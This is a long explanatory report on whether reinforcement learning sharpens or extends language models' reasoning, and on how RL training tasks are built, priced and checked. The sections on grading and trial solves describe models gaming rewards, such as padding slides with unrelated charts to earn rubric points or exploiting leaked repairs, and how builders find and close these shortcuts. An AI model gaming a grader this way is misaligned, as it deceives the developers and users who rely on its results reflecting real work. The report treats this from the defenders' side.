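They also show how a reward for the final answer alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 30% of the time, and the model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. In a large group of attempts, the RL algorithm GRPO gives sound reasoning an average advantage of +0.97 and flawed reasoning −0.24, so sound reasoning becomes more common. This is still sharpening, because the model must already reason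 soundly some of the time.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. Among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution, as did 5 of 6 among the hardest AIME 2024 problems. These samples are small, but a model that checks thousands of solutions also makes mistakes. If it wrongly accepts just one of 1,024 attempts at a problem, it can count a failure as a success. Wen and colleagues tried to limit such errors by also reporting results that counted a solution only if it passed every check.

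Programming is a cleaner test because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues point to a different RL model, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported a lasting lead on a newer set of programming problems. Lucky answers therefore explain only part of the crossover on hard competitions with short numerical answers.

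### Longer and broader training

Many early RL runs were short and covered a single subject. ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on tasks that included mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It concluded that prolonged RL expands what a model can do.

ProRL used a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model, p₀ in the formula. In principle, these resets let the gains from each round multiply. With β = 0.1, a right answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion is still 23,000 times less likely than the common wrong answer after the first round. After a reset and a second round, the two are almost equally likely, and after another reset and a third round, the right answer is about 21,000 times more likely. This works only if the model produces the right answer during the first round,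 when it is still extremely rare.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) then tested which problems each model could solve before and after RL. Several of ProRL's developers were on the team. The models had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at most problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. For the ProRL models, the "before" model was a version of Qwen that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

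| RL model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

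Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, then almost half the time, only one of two separate sets of 4,096 attempts will include a solution. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL lost more than three times as many problems as it gained.

These totals combine tasks with different results. On a hard task of colouring the points of a network, ProRL raised the success rate in one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so RL made the model more reliable at a task it could already solve. On a task of counting animals' legs, the ProRL model's success rate was 28% in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but after 1,024 attempts it was 30%, compared with 40%. On three other tasks, including a larger version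 of the colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested, as we would expect if RL had extended the range of problems the model could solve.

Training for longer did not reliably help. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of RL on mathematics. On a set of olympiad problems, gains fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61.

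They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two separate runs, one with RL and one with supervised fine-tuning. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RL model solved 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. After 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model had solved 66.9% of the problems, the original model 63.2% and the RL model 55.2%. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved on all six benchmarks, whereas RL reduced it on four. These results support Yue and colleagues' contrast between RL and distillation.

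*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for the losses and a possible remedy. It analyses how one RL update changes the total probability of all correct tokens. Raising the scores of correct tokens in the sample and lowering those of wrong ones can only increase this total, but the update's effect on tokens missing from the sample can increase or decrease it. After a batch with mostly positive rewards, the update lowers the scores of all the missing tokens, including rare correct ones.

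Sampling more attempts per problem makes rare solutions more likely to appear. A solution with a 1% chance per attempt is absent from 85% of groups of 16 attempts, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. Liu and colleagues took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. Its mathematics scores started to rise again, while further training with 16 attempts lowered them.

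So some of the apparent limit came from the training method. But the analysis covers only single tokens and a single update. A better score also does not show that the model can solve problems it could never solve before. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts in training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the RL model.

### New combinations of old skills

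For most of these models, outsiders do not know exactly what the pretraining data contained, so a "new" ability may be an old one that nobody had noticed. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems. Each problem presents a chain of arithmetic operations as a story, for example about animals in a zoo.

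Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then used GRPO on problems of various lengths. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the final answer were correct, which largely removes the objection that the model reached the right answers by luck.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as the sharpening account predicts. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally in 128 attempts, raised pass@128 on problems of that length. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Zhang and colleagues call the range from 11 to 14 operations the model's "edge of competence". The gains disappeared when the RL problems were already familiar or far too hard.

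This is some of the best evidence that RL can extend what a model can do. The model was rewarded on problems it could sometimes solve, but it also improved on longer problems that it could almost never solve before. It still needed basic skills from pretraining. RL taught it to apply its arithmetic to a new kind of story when very simple problems of that kind had made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they had made up 0.1% or none.

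The results also suggest why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues tested school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily. Studies that found new abilities often used artificial tasks that pretraining barely covered, so the model had more left to learn from RL.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, studied the first step of such a combination, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. For example, F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns that into 53451. Qu taught three small models each operation until they performed both almost perfectly, then trained them with RL on sequences of two to four operations that mixed F and G. Before RL, some models saw 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences.

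| Model | Worked examples | Pass@1, before → after RL | Pass@64, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |

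The two Qwen models knew both operations but never produced a complete solution, and they learned nothing from RL. After a hundred examples, they succeeded a few times, and RL then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1.

Gemma occasionally managed the combination before RL, although it solved none of the 150 test problems. It solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the 6 only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. These rare successes were enough for RL to raise its success rate on new problems to almost half. A pass@64 of zero on a test is therefore poor evidence that RL will have no successes to reward.

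Other results may also conflict because only some runs find a first success. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate functions and found that RL could then teach it to apply one to the result of another. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), RL brought no improvement on chains of algebra problems when fine-tuning had included no two-part chains, although the model could do each part alone. After fine-tuning on such chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.

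*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) supports Yuan and colleagues. When a model had learned the separate skills, RL kept it ahead of the version without RL for up to 512 attempts. When fine-tuning had already covered the combined task, the version without RL caught up after 32 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar contrast in mathematics. RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RL applied after fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions raised only pass@1. The pass@32 gain is weaker evidence that RL created a new ability, because a lead at 32 attempts could still disappear at 1,000.

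A model that learns to combine skills through RL can still fail at tasks that need a new insight. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate moving objects colliding in boxes. The reward stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped as the model began to pass all the tests on 70% of the training tasks. The model also solved 60% to 70% of the tasks in some unseen combinations, such as a rotating box that also moves, up from almost none before RL. On tasks that needed a new insight, such as those involving motion that repeats perfectly, its success rate stayed near zero.

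### Moving the boundary with a little help

If RL works best on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, developers can look for such tasks and keep updating the training set. Zhang and colleagues recommend tasks that the model usually fails in one attempt but sometimes solves when given many. As the model improves, tasks that were too hard become suitable.

Cai and colleagues used this approach in three rounds of teacher demonstrations and RL, which raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems by how soon the first success came. They called problems solved only after 32 attempts the "frontier" and unsolved problems "beyond" it. The demonstrations covered both kinds. For RL, they kept easier problems in the mix if too many were beyond the model's reach, so that some attempts would earn rewards.

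Across five models, there were 538 cases in which the untrained version failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. The trained versions solved 226 of these but failed in 350 cases overall, so they must have lost about 38 problems that the untrained versions could solve. This balance of gains and losses is far better than in Wu and colleagues' overall totals, where every model lost more problems than it gained.

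The method uses the teacher's solutions, which makes it partly distillation, so the gain does not show what rewards can do alone. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 0% on AIME 2024 in one attempt and 15.2% on MATH500 in this test, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to check competition solutions. The set-up may have cut off long answers or rejected their format, in which case some of the "new" solutions reflect shorter or better-formatted answers rather than new ability.

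Distillation is the most direct way to give a model behaviour that it would not find by itself, but the teacher had to get the ability from somewhere. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model by RL without human-written solutions, then fine-tuned smaller models on 100,000 of that model's solutions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 78.4, compared with 72.6 for one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. An ability can thus be new to the student even if RL only brought out an ability already latent in the teacher.

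### What small models can show about frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Tang and colleagues came closest to the scale of frontier systems with a trillion-parameter model, which reached 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps of RL. A 104-billion-parameter model trained with the same configuration reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps. Both sides of the dispute can explain why RL worked better with the larger base model. A larger model may have more abilities to bring out, and it may also succeed often enough to learn new combinations of abilities.

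Tang and colleagues also found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening. The early rise is evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but pass@1024 also counts lucky answers, and some of the rise may come from the model learning to finish its answers properly. Tang and colleagues themselves describe the discovered reasoning as dormant in the base model.

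In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These solutions don't prove that training can create abilities, because a base model can be capable of producing a solution that nobody has written down. The dispute is about how often the base model would produce such a solution, and we can't infer that from the solution being new.

Search makes the question harder to answer. Suppose a proof needs ten ideas in a row, and the model has a 10% chance of finding each one. A complete proof then appears, on average, once in ten billion attempts. If a proof checker can confirm each idea separately, finding all ten takes about 100 tries. The same base model would fail the usual pass@k test but succeed with the checker, without any RL. In Li and Liu's terms, this is barrier-crossing discovery made possible by search.

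A direct test would be to give the base model the same tools, search method and budget as the trained system and check whether it also finds the proof. Outsiders cannot run this test on the strongest closed models because the companies do not release the base models. According to OpenAI's figures, the companies' base models also improved quickly in 2026, so a success on an open problem may be due as much to pretraining as to RL.

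The small-model studies suggest how RL could greatly extend a strong model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues' models earned rewards on problems they could only just solve, then improved on longer ones. If this can happen repeatedly, a model could end up far beyond its starting point even though every problem it earned a reward for was within its reach at the time. The experiments do not show how many times the process can repeat, and Wu and colleagues found that continued training often makes a model lose some of its earlier solutions.

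Those who think RL only sharpens existing abilities can still argue that, on subjects well covered in pretraining, it mainly makes models produce known solutions more often, and that they often lose rare ones. None of these experiments shows a model learning from rewards alone without first succeeding at least once. Others can argue that RL creates abilities, because it has taught models to solve problems they had practically no chance of solving before, including problems longer than any they were rewarded for solving.

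Part of the disagreement is about how many times a model must fail before we say it lacks an ability. Gemma went from roughly one success in 21,000 attempts to about one in two. That would count as elicitation if we were willing to sample 21,000 times, but as a new ability if we stopped at 64.

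## What does it take to build training tasks, and what do they cost?

A training task for reinforcement learning needs an environment in which the model can act, a written instruction, and a grader that can tell real successes from false ones. In early 2026 most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and the computation to train a model on one task may cost as much or more. Task builders find it harder to supervise experts than to hire them, because a task with a faulty grader can look sound until a model trains on it. Spending on training data grew quickly during 2026 but remained small compared with spending on computing.

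### Turning a code repository into tasks

One environment can serve many tasks. According to Barber and Denain, a copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds, while a programming environment often supports only one, because setting up another copy of some code is fairly cheap.

Programming tasks are also easier to produce because much of the material already exists. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, each proposed change to a project is called a pull request. One that fixes a bug often includes a description of the problem, the repair and a test that detects the bug. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how the developers of SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, automated the remaining work:

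1. They gathered about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 projects with licences that permit reuse.
2. They kept accepted changes that had a good description of the problem, affected more than one file and added or modified tests.
3. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing the project and running its tests.
4. A program installed each project in a container and ran the tests before and after the official repair. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the repair and all of them passed afterwards.

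This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667 tasks from GitHub, to train its V3.2 model.

The last step shows that the official repair passes the tests, but not that every wrong repair fails or that every other correct repair passes. A test may check only one case, or require a function name that the instruction never mentions. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the data industry in China and the United States, OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which Song and colleagues tested their coding model. A check of 138 of its 500 tasks found substantial problems in 59.4% of those checked. The share may differ for the other 362, but even a widely used set of tasks can contain many faults.

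Private code is especially valuable, probably because its repairs were not in the models' pretraining data. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to turn their code into environments. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that data companies spend large sums on other companies' repositories.

### Building a slide-making environment

A slide-making task starts with much less ready-made material. In ChinaTalk's example, a developer that wants its model to make clear, attractive PowerPoint slides asks a data company for a working copy of PowerPoint in which the model can practise. The data company may hire management consultants and designers to write a scoring guide, called a rubric, or to grade sample presentations. These experts also help test the copy for faults.

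Software can check whether a presentation opens and whether its figures match a spreadsheet, but it cannot easily check whether the slides make a good argument. The grader is therefore often another model that applies the experts' rubric. For a presentation on falling sales, the rubric might give points for stating the main cause in the first slide's title, supporting each claim with a chart and leaving out irrelevant details. The model being trained could earn the chart points by adding charts unrelated to the claims, so the experts would have to make that criterion more precise.

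凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes how hired professionals write such criteria. A writer who uses the pseudonym Katya joined a project run by Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project wrote requests that a user might send to a chatbot. For each request, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

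The ideal answer can serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning, and it also helps test the rubric. If the ideal answer gets a low score, the rubric probably contains a mistake. A high score is weaker evidence that the rubric is correct, because a poor answer might get the same score.

### Trial solves and the search for shortcuts

Before using a task, builders can ask a second expert to attempt it without seeing the solution, especially if the model never succeeds at it. An expert who gets stuck may find that the instructions leave out a necessary file or that a button in the copied program does nothing.

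In a bug-fixing task, the trial solver's repair should pass the tests. A slide-making task has many good solutions, so one successful trial is weaker evidence that the grader works. Builders can also have several experts rank a set of presentations and check whether the rubric ranks them in roughly the same order.

The builders then look for shortcuts. They run a model on the task, read the attempts that scored well, fix any weakness it exploited and run it again. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds. The shortcut in a code repository is often a leaked copy of the repair, while in the slide-making program it is more likely to be a loosely worded criterion in the rubric.

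If builders tighten a test to stop cheating, the new test may reject honest solutions, so they have to check it again against both cheating and honest attempts. Faults in the copied program matter too. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are useless because builders make them hastily with AI and leave them full of bugs. A model trained on such a copy may learn to work around bugs that the real website doesn't have.

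### Prices

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more. The interviewees worked for environment start-ups and for newer and leading AI laboratories. Several of the prices come from founders who sell environments, but a researcher at a newer laboratory independently confirmed the usual price of a task.

| Item | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Sellers, confirmed by a laboratory researcher |
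| An exceptionally complex programming task | $20,000, rarely | A seller |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| A contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter | A seller and a laboratory researcher |
| Exclusive use of a task or environment | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Two sellers |
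| In China, a recording of a user's behaviour | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | Industry sources of 虎嗅网 |
| In China, a full recording of a work process | About 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | Industry sources of 虎嗅网 |

The Chinese prices are for recordings, which may come without a grader, so they are not directly comparable with the price of an RL task.

An environment adds less to the cost of each task when more tasks share it. A $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000 per task if it supports 300 tasks, but $10,000 if it supports only 30. Simple website copies are much cheaper. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. OpenAI can also reuse the copies to train later models.

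Exclusive use costs more because the data company gives up further sales of the same product, which would cost it almost nothing to make. If it expects four or five customers, it must charge a single customer four or five times the ordinary price to earn as much. Micro1, a data company, has a gross margin of 80% to 90% on data it can sell to several customers, according to Inc. Russia, which cites a report by TechCrunch.

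The data is also a target for theft because copying it costs little. In March 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. The alleged asking price for a copy was $1 million, less than Mercor was paying its contractors each day. It is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data.

### When a cheap task wastes computing

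RL uses a task many times, so its purchase price is only part of its cost. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the rest. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments and benefits if laboratories pay more for them. They assume that each rollout uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, that a training run makes 64 rollouts per task, and that developers use the task in five runs:

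- One rollout costs 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $7.50.
- One training run costs 64 × $7.50 = $480 per task.
- Five runs cost 5 × $480 = $2,400 per task.

This was a projection for about August 2026. When Erdil and colleagues made it a year earlier, their rollouts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over five runs. The $15 was the price customers paid for Grok 4's output. Erdil and colleagues use this price because a company could sell the computing time instead of using it for training. But the price includes a profit margin, so the developer's own costs are probably lower.

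Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a lower and very rough estimate. It assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 per difficult programming task in one training run. The estimates differ mostly because of the cost of a rollout, which depends on the length of the task and the price of computing.

A simple example shows why this cost matters. Suppose 40% of $100 tasks are usable, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks, and a developer spends $2,400 on computing for every task, good or bad. The full cost per usable task is

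- ($100 + $2,400) / 0.4 = $6,250 for the cheap tasks, and
- ($1,000 + $2,400) / 0.9 = about $3,780 for the expensive ones.

The expensive tasks are the better purchase, even though they cost ten times as much. If computing costs only $50 per task, the cheap set is better, at $375 per usable task compared with about $1,170 for the expensive set. In this example, the two sets cost the same per usable task when computing costs $620 per task. That is well below Mechanize's projection but within Redwood Research's range, so the case for expensive tasks depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate.

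A few trial rollouts can reduce the waste by exposing tasks the model never solves, but they do not reliably catch tasks with a shortcut, because the model scores highly on those.

Erdil and colleagues also predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, because a developer that spends heavily on computing loses more if the tasks are poor. That is a good reason to pay for quality, but not necessarily to spend as much on tasks as on computing. Once a task has a clear instruction and a sound grader, another $1,000 of work may improve it very little. About halfway through the prediction's period, Barber and Denain's interviewees still put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task.

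### What $1 billion buys

Redwood Research considers what would happen if an AI company spent a twentieth of its budget on RL environments. For OpenAI, that would be about $1.5 billion, based on Redwood's estimate that the company would spend about $30 billion in 2025. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending a similar amount, more than $1 billion, on environments over the following year.

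The table shows what $1 billion buys at three prices, assuming one task per environment and, for all three prices, Redwood Research's rate of about $100 for an hour of a software engineer's work. The last two columns give the computing cost of training on all the tasks, based on the two estimates above.

| Price per environment | Number | Work on each | Computing at $2,400 each | Computing at $10 to $1,000 each |
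|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | 1 hour | $24 billion | $100 million to $10 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 10 hours | $2.4 billion | $10 million to $1 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 100 hours | $240 million | $1 million to $100 million |

At $2,400 of computing each, using 10 million cheap environments would cost $24 billion. Barber and Denain give OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026 as $19 billion, so OpenAI could buy that many environments but could not afford to use them all. The table probably understates the computing cost of the expensive environments, since they tend to involve longer tasks.

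At $100 an hour, the whole budget would pay for 10 million hours of labour, or about 5,000 people working full-time for a year. Redwood Research expects each environment to take less work because builders can produce many similar ones from a single design. But the resulting tasks are less varied, and Erdil and colleagues warn that they also tend to give weaker training signals.

### Why quality control is the bottleneck

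One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said the limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

Checking a task can take nearly as much expertise as writing it. A reviewer who does not understand tax law may miss a wrong answer in a tax task's rubric. If a second tax expert checks the task by solving it from scratch, the builder has to pay both experts. A model used as a reviewer may miss the same mistakes that a model would make in training.

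The cheapest tasks leave little money for this. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a financial document described by The Information and relayed in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). At that share, a $200 task would leave about $130 for contractors. This would pay for less than three hours of writing, trial solving and review at $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement Katya answered. Lawyers and doctors would probably cost more.

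Contractors may also have reasons to work quickly instead of carefully. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that it was difficult to keep contractors motivated and to keep them from using language models to do the work. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working for a data company said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that took longer, while the number of workers tripled. This is only one person's account, but under such rules a worker who stops to fix a confusing instruction can lose money.

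AI developers have become stricter about the data they buy. 虎嗅网 reports that they now calculate the return on it, compare training runs with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data is disorderly. Such a comparison can show that a set of 1,000 tasks is useless, but it doesn't easily identify which tasks are faulty. Some suppliers also reportedly hire experts to endorse data that a model produced, so an expert's name on a task doesn't prove that the expert wrote it.

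Erdil and colleagues expect laboratories to prefer full-time specialists who spend months on a project over large numbers of low-paid contractors. Mechanize sells this kind of work, but the prediction fits what the interviewees said about skill. They valued subject knowledge and long experience with current models more than training in machine learning, because a task writer has to know where a model is likely to fail.

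### Who builds the tasks

AI developers build some tasks themselves to avoid paying a supplier's profit margin and to keep their training priorities secret. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI was building its own human data team in early 2026, while Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies, probably in part to lower prices. Developers with popular products can also turn users' work into tasks, as the coding company Cursor does.

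Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Larger data companies, including Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing, began by supplying experts to write and grade answers but now sell environments too. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Mercor had bought Deeptune, which builds environments. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI, which also sells environments, said that RL made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

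Companies that make business software have an advantage in building training tasks because they know how people use their products and where users get stuck. Barber and Denain list partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the shopping and payment companies Shopify and Stripe. They think such partners often help build environments or tasks, though the companies have not published the details.

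### How much the industry earns

Mercor's figures show how quickly spending has grown. Kannegieter puts its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $1 billion in the spring of 2026. The financial document that 茄子 describes shows revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year, up 70% from a year earlier, with about 91% coming from AI model developers. In November Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced gross annualised revenue of $3 billion, based on $250 million in the latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). This is Mercor's own figure, and if contractors still receive about two-thirds of it, the company keeps about $1 billion.

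Other companies grew too. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1's gross annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, and that Handshake's passed $1 billion earlier in 2026. Investors apparently expect demand to continue. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that they valued Mercor in November at twice its October 2025 valuation. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Foody writes that large companies outside the AI industry are now buying Mercor's services to test and train models for their own work.

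All these revenue figures include other services, such as grading answers and testing models, so they overstate the market for RL environments. They are still small compared with the cost of computing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate. Mercor's gross revenue from all its customers was less than a tenth of that. However, Anthropic's total also includes the computing it uses to serve customers, so data is a larger share of the cost of training a model than this comparison suggests.

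### Sales to Chinese laboratories

The six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to industry sources cited by Forbes, as reported in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. This figure also covers more than RL environments, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that there is no separate estimate for the environments.

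ChinaTalk identified at least nine American companies that sell to Chinese laboratories, and some sellers depend on this business far more than others. One of the nine, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annualised revenue from China, while Mercor's share was 2% in the second quarter of 2026. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers. China's own data industry is also growing. 虎嗅网 reports that UniPat, which is less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

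Chinese laboratories reportedly buy some of the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies have already found them useful. This saves money on quality control, since the first buyer has paid for the failed purchases and trial runs. Exclusive contracts prevent a supplier from reselling the same environment, but its staff can still use what they learned about shortcuts and faulty rubrics when building a similar one for another customer.

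## Why are some abilities much harder to train than others?

Some abilities are hard to train because developers can't create good training tasks for them, however much they spend. Training works best when a grader can check the result, the model can repeat the task many times from the same starting point, feedback comes soon, and someone can write down the context the task requires. Competition mathematics meets all four conditions, while running a business meets almost none. Developers try to make other work easier to train by building copies of software for models to practice in and by having models grade answers against written guides. Researchers disagree about how much skill at gradable work carries over to work that nobody can grade reliably.

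### Four properties of trainable work

A reliable check matters because RL reinforces whatever scores well. Tasks must also be repeatable, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which must start from the same situation. Suppose eight agents try to buy the last ticket on a live website, and all eight act competently but in slightly different ways. The fastest gets the ticket and a reward of 1, and the other seven get 0. GRPO gives the winner an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so the update reinforces whatever incidental habits the lucky agent had.

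Slow feedback limits how often the model can learn. If it takes six months to judge an attempt at building a company, 100 rounds of RL take 50 years, even if all the attempts in each round run at the same time.

Context matters because a model can act only on information it has or can find. A competition problem contains everything the solver needs, but office work can depend on facts that a worker knows and nobody has written down, such as that one client hates phone calls or that last year's budget contains an error.

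The ratings below are rough and describe typical cases.

| Kind of work | Can a grader check the result? | Can the model repeat the same attempt? | Does feedback come soon? | Can someone write down the context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes, with an answer key or proof checker | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Yes, the problem contains it |
| Software repair | Mostly, with tests | Yes, in copies of the code | Yes, within minutes or hours | Mostly, in the code and the bug report |
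| Computer use | Usually, if the grader can see the software's data | Only in copies of websites | Usually within hours | Partly, across messages, files and old records |
| Running a business project | Partly, since profit has many causes | No | No, after months or years | Very little |
| Literary judgement | Only roughly, by expert opinion | Yes | Yes, if a judge is available | Partly, since readers draw on wide reading |

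A business is fairly easy to score, because its accounts show whether it made money. But nobody can restart the same company in the same market a thousand times to find out which decision determined the result. With literary judgement, the difficulty is scoring. A model can interpret the same poem a thousand times in an hour, but there is no answer key to check the interpretations against.

### Computer use

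In computer use, a model operates software by receiving screenshots and responding with mouse clicks and keystrokes. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, asked why progress on computer use had been so slow when it is easy to check whether an order went through. His main answer was that an ability must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of some code, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. He also mentioned other causes, such as the shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

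Training data for web tasks is hard to collect on real websites. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *CUA-Gym* that these sites require logins, limit how often programs can visit, and give trainers no way to set up or reset their contents. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Fara-1.5* that tasks on live sites also expire, as when a travel date passes. Their agents could not safely make purchases or send messages on real sites, so recordings of those agents could teach a model to search for a flight but not to book one.

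The remedy is to copy the application, and coding models now do much of that work. Wang and colleagues used them to build 94 web applications and 32,112 graded tasks, which also cover 16 desktop programs:

1. One agent studies a real application and writes a specification. A second writes the copy, and a third clicks every control and reports faults until the copy matches the specification.
2. For each task, another agent sets up the starting state and an example of the finished state.
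3. A separate agent writes the grader from the task description and the two states. It cannot see how the other agent produced the finished state, because it might then write a grader that checks for those particular steps.
4. The agents revise their work until the grader tells the two states apart. Votes by language models and trial attempts then remove unclear or impossible tasks.

The copies make repetition possible because a program can load any starting state into them. The same mail application can open with an empty inbox or a large backlog, and each agent's changes stay in its own session.

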